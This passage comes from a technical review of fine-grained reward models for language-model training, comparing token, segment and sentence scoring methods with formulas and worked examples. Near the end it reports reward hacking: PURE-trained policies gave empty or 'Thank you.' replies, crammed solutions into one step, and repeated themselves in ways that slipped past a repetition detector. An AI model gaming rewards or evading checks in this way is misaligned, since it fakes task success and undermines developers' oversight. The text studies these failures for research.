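| ImplicitPRM, 8 billion, mathematics data | Final answer | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8 billion (better of two) | Each step | 28.4 |
| TCRM, 8 billion, general preferences | Whole response | 23.7 |

TCRM had the highest average among the models without step labels, but only by 1.7 points, and it was far behind the best model with them. Size explains little of that gap, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored 73.5. Step labels alone don't explain it either, because the RLHFlow model had them and scored 28.4. TCRM's own score depended heavily on its training data, falling by almost half when it was trained on general preferences instead of mathematics problems.

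### Scores that must add up to the preference

TCRM trains intermediate scores to predict the whole-response score. Another approach computes the whole-response score from the token scores. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a network to give each token a reward between 0 and 1, combines the rewards into one score per response, and trains the network until those scores match the preferences.

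The choice of how to combine them matters. A plain sum of positive rewards favours longer text, just as raw probabilities do, and an average removes this bias. Yang and colleagues also tried a soft maximum, which up to a scaling constant is

$$\beta \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is small, the highest token reward dominates this expression. That suits tasks where success depends mostly on one key word, such as writing a short prompt for a text classifier. Reversing the sign of $\beta$ gives a soft minimum, in which the lowest token reward dominates. This seems suited to factual writing, where one false claim can spoil an answer.

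In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that single tokens are too small to judge. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "Brit" and "redd", whose value depends on the letters that follow. They therefore score short segments, starting a new one wherever the entropy, a measure of a language model's uncertainty about the next token, exceeds 1.75. Many words could follow "The third most common gas is", so a new segment would probably start there. "Dioxide" is almost certain to follow "carbon", so the two would stay together.

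The network learns segment rewards whose average fits the preferences. Policy training then divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. As a check, the researchers trained a policy on segment rewards from an ordinary reward model, and it did worse than it had before training.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score whole sentences. As in TCRM, each score is the change the sentence causes, calculated by subtracting the score at the end of the previous sentence from the score at the end of this one. They train the model by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to a weighted sum of the sentence scores.

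The weights have to differ. If all of them equal $w$, the intermediate scores cancel and the sum becomes

$$w\,[\,r(x, y) - r(x)\,]$$

The prompt's score, $r(x)$, is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one response's score from the other's. This leaves a standard reward model with untrained intermediate scores. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by learning the weights. A sentence's weight is meant to be higher when the text up to and including it is close in meaning to the complete response. The resulting model was 2.7 points more accurate than a whole-response model on RewardBench. In an example about a student considering leaving college, it gave high scores to two practical suggestions and a low score to a complaint that school is dull.

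Q-RM, from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, returns to single tokens. Its name refers to the Q-value, which in reinforcement learning is the total reward to expect after a particular choice. The network outputs a number $Z$ for each token in its context, and training uses the average over each response:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(\bar{Z}_A - \bar{Z}_B) - \gamma\big)$$

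Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, $Z$ differs from the Q-value by the same amount for every token the policy could have chosen at that point. Comparing possible next tokens by $Z$ therefore gives the same result as comparing them by Q-value.

Getting from this proof to the training formula takes two simplifications, so the token scores are only approximate Q-values. The formula assumes that the ideal policy puts almost all its probability on one token at each step, which is more plausible for arithmetic than for an essay, where many next words are equally good. It also treats $\gamma$ as constant, although it varies from pair to pair in the derivation.

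Chen, Yang and colleagues also criticise log-ratio scores like ImplicitPRM's, because a token's probability does not reliably indicate its quality. In one arithmetic example, a DPO-based model gave its largest rewards to line breaks and overlooked the dollar amounts that determined the answer, while Q-RM gave a wrong amount a low score. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Q-RM ranked complete solutions less accurately than a whole-response model did. Even so, a policy trained on Q-RM's scores with PPO solved 72.2% of the problems, compared with 66.3% for one trained on the whole-response model's scores.

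### Dividing up a finished score

Attribution methods take a trained reward model and divide its score among the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the attention weights in the model's last layer, which determine how much each token contributes to the final hidden state. The method rescales the weights to add up to 1 over the response and gives each token that share of the score. If a response scores 0.8 and the token "argon" has a rescaled weight of 0.3, that token gets 0.24. The reward model already computes the attention weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

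Chan and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the original score, because the shares of each response add up to its score and the best policy depends only on those totals. The same is true of equal or randomly chosen shares. The proof therefore shows that the method does not harm the final objective, but it is no evidence that attention picks out the right tokens.

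*SCAR* (2025) criticises attention weights as a heuristic and replaces them with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when added to different combinations of the other segments. Nikulkov's results support the criticism. On ProcessBench, the attention method scored 24.7 when applied to his mathematics-trained TCRM, compared with 44.9 for the same model's score differences.

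Gradients offer another way to estimate a token's effect. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Grad2Reward*, the score comes from a language model acting as a judge, which answers "True" or "False" to whether a response meets a written criterion. For each token, the method computes

$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the network's input) and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the verdict with respect to that embedding. The result estimates how much the verdict's log-probability would fall if an all-zero vector replaced the token. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all tokens. A softmax then turns them into positive shares that add up to 1.

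Every token's reward for a given criterion therefore has the same sign, even if the token made the verdict less likely. If the response fails a criterion, all its tokens get zero reward for that criterion, so the rewards don't show where the response went wrong. A criterion with a negative weight, such as "contains a false claim", can still concentrate a penalty on the tokens that led to the verdict.

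Performance depends on the formula as well as on the use of gradients. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a small Qwen policy scored 44.5 with these rewards and 39.5 with ordinary GRPO. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues used only the size of the gradient, the policy scored 38 to 39. They present that result as an improvement on GRPO, but they compare it with a GRPO score of 32.2, which their main results give as the untrained model's score.

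*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026; latest version October 2026) presents a related method, P2T. It takes a reward model that scores each step of a solution and estimates how the step's score would change if a neutral "null" token replaced each token in turn. P2T needs no training beyond that of the step-level model.

P2T then adds a share of the step's score to every token's reward, in proportion to the size of the token's effect, ignoring the sign. Suppose a step scores −0.8 and has two tokens, with effects of −0.6 and +0.2. Their shares are 75% and 25% of the score. The default settings add half of each share to the step's score, so the rewards are −1.1 and −0.9. The second token improved the step but still gets a slightly larger penalty than the step's own −0.8.

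Keeping the sign of each token's share worked less well than using unsigned shares. A seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics tests after ordinary GRPO, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, 52.6% with signed shares of that score and 53.8% with unsigned ones. Wu, Tan and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative shares within a step don't balance. The result also depended on the null token, which replaces a token to measure its effect. A padding token gave 53.8% and an all-zero vector 51.4%. The marker that ends a chat turn gave 50.3%, so dividing up the step's score no longer helped.

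### Two meanings of a token score

A low token score can mean that the token is wrong, or that it lowered the expected result. Error detectors such as LettuceDetect produce the first kind of score, and TCRM's differences are the second kind. The two often agree, as they do at the wrong Fibonacci number, but they disagree when a response corrects itself.

Suppose the answer about atmospheric gases continues: "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide. Correction: it is argon." The table gives invented values for a reward model that predicts the final score well:

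| Text | Is it wrong? | Expected final score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two correct sentences | No | 0.65 | – |
| "The third most common gas is carbon dioxide." | Yes | 0.25 | −0.40 |
| "Correction:" | No | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| "it is argon." | No | 0.60 | +0.15 |

An error label and the change in expected score both penalise the false sentence. The error label treats the correction like any other true statement, while the change in expected score rewards it for restoring most of the lost score. This second method gives its largest reward to "Correction:", although the word states no fact. Attention shares would give even "carbon dioxide" a positive reward, because the finished response scores 0.60 and no share is negative.

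Now suppose the policy has learned to correct this mistake every time. The expected score would barely drop at "carbon dioxide" because the correction is almost certain to follow, even though the sentence is still false. A score of the second kind therefore depends on what usually comes next, as Nikulkov acknowledges. In a TCRM, that means the continuations in its training data, which can differ from what the current policy would write.

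Harmless words can also lower the expected reward. For a question about the capital of Italy, Nikulkov's TCRM gave its highest score to the answer "Rome". For "It is Rome", the score fell at "It is" and rose again at "Rome". The words "It is" are not wrong, but the reward model gives direct replies higher scores.

To show a reader which statements to distrust, a system needs token scores that label errors. For training, there is a case for both error labels and changes in expected score. The change in expected score is close to what PPO's advantage is supposed to measure, and it rewards the policy for fixing its mistakes. But if a wrong date in a long report doesn't affect the final score, the expected score shouldn't drop there either, while an error label can still mark the date.

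### Why many token scores fit the same preferences

A preference depends only on the total scores of two complete responses, so it can't determine how each total divides among the parts. Suppose response A totals 1.5 and response B totals 0.5. If only B's third sentence is false, sensible scores for B's sentences would be 0.6, 0.6 and −0.7. Scores of −0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 would penalize the first sentence, which is true, but give the same total, predicted preference and loss.

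More comparisons help only in part. If another response differs from B in nothing but its last sentence, comparing the two shows which ending is better. But a model can always move credit along the response without changing any total. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero at the start and end of every response, and change each part's score to

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

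where $s_t$ is the text before part $t$ and $s_{t+1}$ is the text after it. Summed over the response, the added terms cancel. If $\Phi$ is 5 after the first sentence and zero everywhere else, the first sentence gains five points and the second loses five. No number of whole-response comparisons could show that this is wrong, whether the model adds the scores or averages them. A standard reward model is the extreme case, with the entire score at the last token.

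This adjustment is called potential-based reward shaping, and *SCAR* cites Ng and colleagues for showing that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Which tokens get the credit can still affect how quickly a policy learns and whether it gets close to the best policy in the available training time.

Each method therefore relies on an added assumption to assign credit within a response. TCRM's is the most specific, because once the final scores and the likely continuations are fixed, each point in the response can have only one expected score. When a model averages token or segment rewards, the assignment depends more on the network's tendency to score similar text similarly. Attribution methods use a formula chosen by their developers.

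Researchers therefore also can't tell from accuracy at ranking complete responses whether token scores are in the right place. To check that, they need text with the errors marked. The studies of segment rewards, sentence rewards and Q-RM illustrate their scores with a few examples and otherwise rely on ranking accuracy or the quality of the trained policy. TCRM, ImplicitPRM and the attention method have been tested on such text in ProcessBench, but only on mathematics and only at the level of whole steps.

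## How segment and token labels become training updates

Before labels can change a policy, developers must turn them into numbers, attach each number to a token and combine the numbers into advantages. A poor rule for doing this can waste good labels. In the BALTO experiments on financial questions, one change to the reward for correct tokens cut the trained policy's score from 53.6 to 25.3, although the same evaluator produced the labels.

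### Rewards at the end of each segment

Wu and colleagues combine their reward models for relevance, facts and completeness by giving each token the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Reward model $k$ divides the response $y$ into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the reward $R_k$. $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 at the segment's last token and 0 elsewhere, so the reward arrives only at that token. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model at every token.

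Take the three-sentence answer about atmospheric gases, which has no commas, so each sentence is also a single sub-sentence. Suppose the reward models label every sentence relevant and only the third one false, and give the whole answer a completeness score of −0.2:

| Last token of | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen sentence | +0.30 | +0.50 | – | +0.80 |
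| Oxygen sentence | +0.30 | +0.50 | – | +0.80 |
| Carbon dioxide sentence | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.26 |

All other tokens get only the drift penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled a token's probability, that penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07.

PPO then spreads these rewards backwards to the tokens that led to them:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big[\,r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\,\big]$$

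Here $V$ is the value model's prediction of the rewards still to come, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how far back a prediction error affects earlier tokens. The bracketed term is negative when the outcome at token $t'$ was worse than the value model predicted.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and the value model predicted +0.54 just before the last token of the carbon dioxide sentence. The actual reward was −0.26, a surprise of −0.80. The word "carbon", two tokens earlier, gets about −0.72 from this surprise, and the first word of the sentence gets about −0.53. A token 100 positions earlier would get a penalty smaller than 0.01. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the false sentence, even if the value model never learned which word was wrong. It also falls on the harmless words in that sentence, because the label covers all of them.

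### Why summed rewards favour longer answers

Under this formula, each additional segment adds its own reward to the total. A true and relevant sentence without commas adds 0.8. A true but irrelevant one adds 0.2, because the 0.5 reward for factuality exceeds the 0.3 penalty for irrelevance. A policy can therefore raise its total by copying true, comma-free sentences from the source passages, even if they don't help answer the question. If a true but irrelevant sentence has one comma, it lowers the total by 0.1, because its two irrelevant sub-sentences are penalized 0.6.

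Wu and colleagues tested what each reward model contributed by training without it. The table gives the results on their development set, as judged by the reward models themselves:

| Reward models used | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Correct sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
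| Without facts | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance model, answers became 76% longer, and the policy copied much of the source passages into them. The share of correct sentences fell, so with rewards of +1 and −1, the average factual reward per sentence dropped from 0.65 to 0.54. The total factual reward per answer probably still rose, by almost 50% if sentences stayed about the same length, because the answers were longer.

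Without the factual model, the policy tended to answer directly and ignore the passages, which led to many hallucinations.

Smaller changes to the weights also altered the answers. Keeping the other two weights fixed, Wu and colleagues tried three weights for relevance and measured the results on the test set:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Correct sentences | Completeness score |
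|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

This direction matches the reward arithmetic, in which a true but irrelevant sentence adds 0.1 at the highest of these weights and 0.3 at the lowest. Wu and colleagues also read 30 sets of answers and found the same trade-off in 24. They present the weights as a way to adapt a policy to different users, some of whom want a short, direct answer and others more background. Any choice of weights therefore favors some answer length, even if developers don't intend it.

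Part of the trade-off may come from the relevance model's errors, which were mostly on background information. If the model wrongly penalises useful background, increasing its weight removes text that a reader would have wanted.

### Rewarding the change in a score

For their experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding each sentence for how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. If $P$ is the toxicity score from Perspective, sentence $j$ gets

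$$R_j = P(y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \ldots, y_j)$$

Suppose a response has three sentences, and the score is 0 before the first sentence, then 0.05, 0.40 and 0.35 after each successive sentence. The rewards are −0.05, −0.35 and +0.05, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty.

These rewards add up to −0.35. As with the score differences in Nikulkov's TCRM, the intermediate scores cancel and only the two ends remain:

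$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} R_j = P(\varnothing) - P(y) = \big[1 - P(y)\big] + \big[P(\varnothing) - 1\big]$$

$P(\varnothing)$ is the score before the response begins. The first bracket on the right is the whole-response reward that Wu and colleagues used as their baseline, and the second is constant across all responses to a given prompt. In the example, the whole-response reward is 0.65 and the constant is −1. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum.

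A longer response therefore doesn't earn more reward for its length alone. The policy could still add harmless sentences to dilute a toxic one, as the third sentence did in the example, but it could do the same under the whole-response score. Splitting the score into changes shows where the toxicity arose without adding a new way to exploit the score, but it requires one call to Perspective per sentence instead of one per response.

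Ordinary sentence labels lack this property, since a sum of +1s and −1s grows with the number of correct sentences.

### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The general rule is potential-based reward shaping, the adjustment that can move credit along a response without changing its total. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked it out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* for any task in which a system moves between states by taking actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, and add to the original reward

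$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The theorem is that every policy that was optimal for the original rewards is optimal for the new ones, and the reverse.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title as the paper, goes through the proof. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the highest total reward a policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the added reward, it becomes

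$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term depends on the state but not on the action, so it is the same for every possible next token and doesn't change which one is best.

When training doesn't discount later rewards, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state that gives no more rewards, and that $\Phi$ be zero there. A limit on response length satisfies the first condition. When training does discount later rewards, the added reward must include the factor $\gamma$, because plain differences in $\Phi$ no longer cancel.

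Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless developers know more about the task, any added reward without this form may change which policy is best, except a positive rescaling of the original reward. Klassen's slides give a well-known example, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point. With a potential, the penalty for riding away exactly cancels the reward for riding back, so a full circle adds no reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express this condition by requiring the added rewards to sum to zero around any loop.

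A language model can't return to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer. Since each text has only one history, developers could describe any segment rewards as changes in a potential, the running total of the rewards so far. But segment rewards usually violate the condition that the potential be zero when the response ends. The running total is higher after twelve correct sentences than after six, so a model can get more reward by adding sentences, much as an agent can by riding in circles. The toxicity rewards meet the condition because their potential, one minus the toxicity of the text so far, returns to zero when the response ends.

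This doesn't make segment rewards a mistake, because Wu and colleagues used them to define what they want from an answer, not to preserve an existing whole-response score. But the theorem then doesn't rule out rewards that favour the wrong answers.

The theorem leaves developers free to choose $\Phi$, and a good choice can make learning easier. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the total reward the best policy could still expect from each state. On average, every best action then earns zero and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward. TCRM's intermediate scores approximate a similar quantity, although not for the best policy.

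### Balancing rewards and penalties within a response

BALTO handles length differently, by making the positive and negative numbers in each response cancel. If its evaluator marks $N^-$ tokens of a response as wrong, $N^+$ as supported and the rest as neutral, Li and colleagues set the advantages to

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if token } t \text{ is supported} \\ 0 & \text{if token } t \text{ is neutral} \end{cases}$$

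With 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.1. The totals are −4 and +4. If the policy had written 40 more supported tokens, each supported token would get +0.05 and the positive total would still be +4, so adding safe claims doesn't increase it.

A response with no wrong tokens gets zero on every token, so adding safe claims again earns no reward. If a response has wrong tokens but no supported ones, only the penalties apply.

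BALTO uses these numbers directly as advantages, so it needs no value model and doesn't compare responses with one another. It can therefore learn from a group in which all eight responses contain errors, whereas GRPO with a pass-or-fail score can't. This matters for the financial questions because 76.6% of all the hallucinations there were in groups in which most responses had an error.

Oddly, this rule gives supported tokens a larger reward in a response with more errors. With 8 wrong tokens instead of 4, each supported token in the example would get +0.2, although the supported text is no better. In a response with 30 wrong tokens and 10 supported ones, each supported token would get +3. Advantages can therefore exceed 1 when wrong tokens are the majority, although Li and colleagues state that they stay between −1 and 1.

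They tested variations on the rule by training Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. The table splits the combined score into its two parts, the share of responses without a hallucination and the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer:

| Rule or labels | Faithful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rule | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
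| Fixed reward of 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% | 25.3 |
| Fixed reward of 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
| Half the balanced reward | 87.5% | 43.4% | 38.0 |
| Twice the balanced reward | 90.2% | 54.1% | 48.8 |
| Penalty on the whole claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

The untrained model was faithful in 34.6% of its responses. With penalties alone, the policy became more faithful but made far fewer claims. With fixed rewards, it kept more of its claims but hallucinated almost as often as before training, probably because supported tokens far outnumber wrong ones. In a response with 4 wrong and 40 supported tokens, a fixed reward of 1 per supported token makes the total reward ten times the total penalty.

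That explanation is incomplete. It predicts that a reward of 1 does more harm than 0.3, but the larger reward gave a more faithful policy here and on RAGTruth. It gave a less faithful policy only on ConFiQA, a set of questions whose source passages contradict well-known facts.

In the same example, marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong would put 8 of the 12 penalties on correct text, whereas missing an error would not penalize any correct text.

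The balanced rule did not remove the tendency towards caution. Under this rule, 42% of the trained policy's responses still contained fewer claims than the untrained model's.

### Whether balancing makes the updates less noisy

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for their rule, that it reduces the variance of the updates. Each update is a weighted sum of token gradients, with the advantages as weights. They assume that every token's gradient has the same variance, $\sigma^2$, and that the correlations between gradients are not negative on average. For a response of $T$ tokens, they prove that

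$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,E[(N^-)^2]\,\sigma^2$$

GRPO's bound grows with response length because every token has a weight and the squared weights average 1. BALTO's bound depends only on the number of wrong tokens, because the absolute values of its weights add up to $2N^-$. BALTO's variance must therefore be lower whenever $4\,E[(N^-)^2]$ is less than $T$.

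With four wrong tokens in every response, this condition holds for any response longer than 64 tokens. But longer responses usually contain more errors. If a constant share $c$ of the tokens is wrong, then $N^- = cT$ and the condition becomes

$$T < \frac{1}{4c^2}$$

At the measured average error share of 2.77%, the limit is about 326 tokens. A 1,000-token response would contain about 28 wrong tokens, but the condition allows at most 15. Using the median share of 1.87% raises the limit to about 715 tokens. These limits fall if the number of errors varies between responses, because the average of the squared error counts is then larger than the square of the average count. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for long reports, and Li and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a small share of errors is not enough.

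BALTO's updates could still be less noisy on long responses, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The upper bound assumes the worst case, in which the noise in the individual gradients always adds up. If the gradients were uncorrelated, the variance for 4 wrong and 40 supported tokens would be $4.4\sigma^2$, not the bound's $64\sigma^2$. The proof also leaves out clipping and division by response length, both of which affect real training.

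During training on RAGTruth, BALTO's gradients had an average size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the methods with response-level rewards. The smaller size is weak evidence that BALTO's gradients are less noisy, because dividing all of GRPO's advantages by ten would also shrink its gradients tenfold, reducing the useful part of each update as much as the noise.

A second theorem concerns a policy that almost always succeeds. If the success rate is $p$, GRPO with a pass-or-fail score gives a failed response the advantage $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, whose magnitude grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. In practice, developers calculate the success rate from the group, so with eight responses the most extreme case is one failure and seven successes, which gives the failure an advantage of only about −2.6.

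### Sentence labels that flip the sign

Some methods keep GRPO's comparison between responses and use finer labels to correct it. In FSPO, from *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), an automatic checker compares each sentence of a policy's reasoning with supplied evidence. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward for the response is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Because the sentence scores are averaged, adding sentences doesn't automatically raise the reward.

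GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per response. FSPO then reverses the sign for any sentence whose label disagrees with it. The table applies the rule to two of the advantages from the earlier group of four responses:

| Response's advantage | Supported sentence | Neutral sentence | Contradicted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.93 | +0.93 | +0.93 | −0.93 |
| −1.67 | +1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

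In the response with the carbon dioxide error, the sentences about nitrogen and oxygen now become more likely instead of less. A neutral remark such as "Wait" still becomes more or less likely depending on how the whole response is judged.

The labels set the direction of each update, but the size depends on how the response's reward compares with the rest of the group. The false sentence about carbon dioxide gets an advantage of −1.67 in the worst response of the group, and would get only −0.19 in a response close to the average. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and reversing the sign changes nothing. Li and Ng write that a supported or contradicted sentence always produces an update even when the answer is wrong, but their formula doesn't guarantee this.

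To separate the two uses of the labels, Li and Ng trained one policy with the sentence scores only in the response's reward and another with the sign changes as well. Adding the sign changes improved results on mathematics and on a test of recognising hallucinated answers. Li and colleagues compared FSPO with BALTO on the financial questions. The FSPO policy made more claims, but only 59.4% of its responses were free of hallucinations, compared with 92.5% for BALTO. Its combined score was also lower, at 48.7 against 53.6. The version of FSPO that Li and colleagues tested used the share of supported claims as the response's reward, so it was not identical to the original.

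### Separate rewards for truth and information

RLFH accepts that rewards add up and sets their sizes to discourage guessing. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, have the policy split its own response into single facts and check each one against retrieved documents. It also rates how informative each fact is, from 1 to 5. The reward for truth goes to the last token of the statement:

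$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,\lvert g(k_{\text{info}})\rvert$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, $f$ is +0.45 for a correct statement, −1.0 for one the documents neither confirm nor contradict, and −1.7 for a wrong one. Hedging a wrong statement reduces the penalty slightly, to −1.5. The function $g$ increases the penalty for errors in important statements. It is 1.0 for a rating of 4 and −0.2 for a rating of 1. The value of $\alpha$ is 1.

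With this reward alone, a statement rated 4 would be worth making only if it had at least a 79% chance of being correct, ignoring unverifiable statements. A policy could then do best by saying very little. Each sentence therefore also earns a reward for information:

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon, \textstyle\sum_i g(k^i_{\text{info}})\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is a weight of 1.2, $\mu$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is −0.9. With natural logarithms, a sentence with one statement rated 4 receives 1.2 × ln 2, or about 0.83. Adding this to the reward for truth lowers the statement's break-even chance of being correct to about 40%. A second such statement in the same sentence adds 0.49, so it is worth including only if its chance of being correct is above 56%.

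The logarithm makes each additional fact in a sentence add less reward, but the count restarts with the next sentence. Two facts earn 1.32 for information in one sentence and 1.66 when split across two. The formula therefore favours short sentences, although Wen and colleagues don't report whether their policies learned to split them.

The trained policy became more cautious. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of requests for biographies before training and 59% afterwards. The average number of correct facts in its answers fell from 20.9 to 17.5, but the number of incorrect facts fell further, from 23.1 to 15.5.

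BALTO's tests with fixed rewards imitate one part of RLFH. They left out the value model, the reward for information and the much larger penalties for errors, so their poor results don't show that RLFH would fail.

### The minimum instead of the sum

Summing rewards has another weakness when one mistake can ruin a response. A policy can make up for incorrect steps with a few high-scoring ones, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues encountered this problem in *Stop Summation* (2025) when they trained policies on mathematics with a reward model that scores each step.

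Their example is a solution with three steps of preparation followed by six steps of calculation, in which the fifth step contains the first error. The table compares the advantages under two rules, leaving out the baseline and the drift penalty. Under the summing rule, a step's advantage is the total of its own reward and all later ones:

| Step | Reward | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from the soft minimum |
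|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preparation) | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (preparation) | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (preparation) | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum makes the preparation much more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the solution is wrong. Over many updates, the policy learns to keep preparing without ever solving the problem.

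Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step instead. The worst step and those before it get the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. To do this with ordinary training software, they multiply each reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, not a length. As it approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. The table uses $T = 1$, which gives a soft minimum, and the largest penalty falls on the first error. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$ for training.

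Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five mathematics tests. Training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to about 30% by step 80. Training with the minimum reward stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%.

Scoring a response by its minimum label suits proofs better than long reports. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, but a report with one wrong date is still more useful than a report with ten. If sentences are labeled +1 or −1, both reports score −1, so correcting nine of the ten errors would not raise the score. Almost all long reports would score the same.

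Taking the minimum also reverses the incentive on length. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution has few steps. From about step 270, the policy trained with the minimum began to exploit this. It wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing, and the reward model scored them highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high scores to the reward model being a decoder, which scores the first words without information about whether a solution will follow.

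A different baseline led to another exploit. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which left no separate steps to score.

Checking the final answers for a tenth of the training problems reduced the exploitation, and the policy's average rose to 53.3%. But in one Qwen2.5-7B run where Cheng and colleagues had doubled the step rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting solutions as wrong when a program detected repetition helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

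## How well a single score registers errors in a long response

A whole-response score can penalise an error only if the error lowers the score. If a reward model misses a wrong date on the fourth page of a report, training cannot penalise that error, however well it divides the score among tokens. Common tests of reward models reveal little about how often they miss errors in long responses, because the responses in the tests are short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average response length in seven such tests ranged from 94 to 446 tokens.

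### Choosing the best of four long responses

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on longer texts in *Long-form RewardBench*. Their benchmark has five tasks: open-ended questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The better responses average 3,208 tokens and the worse ones 2,741.

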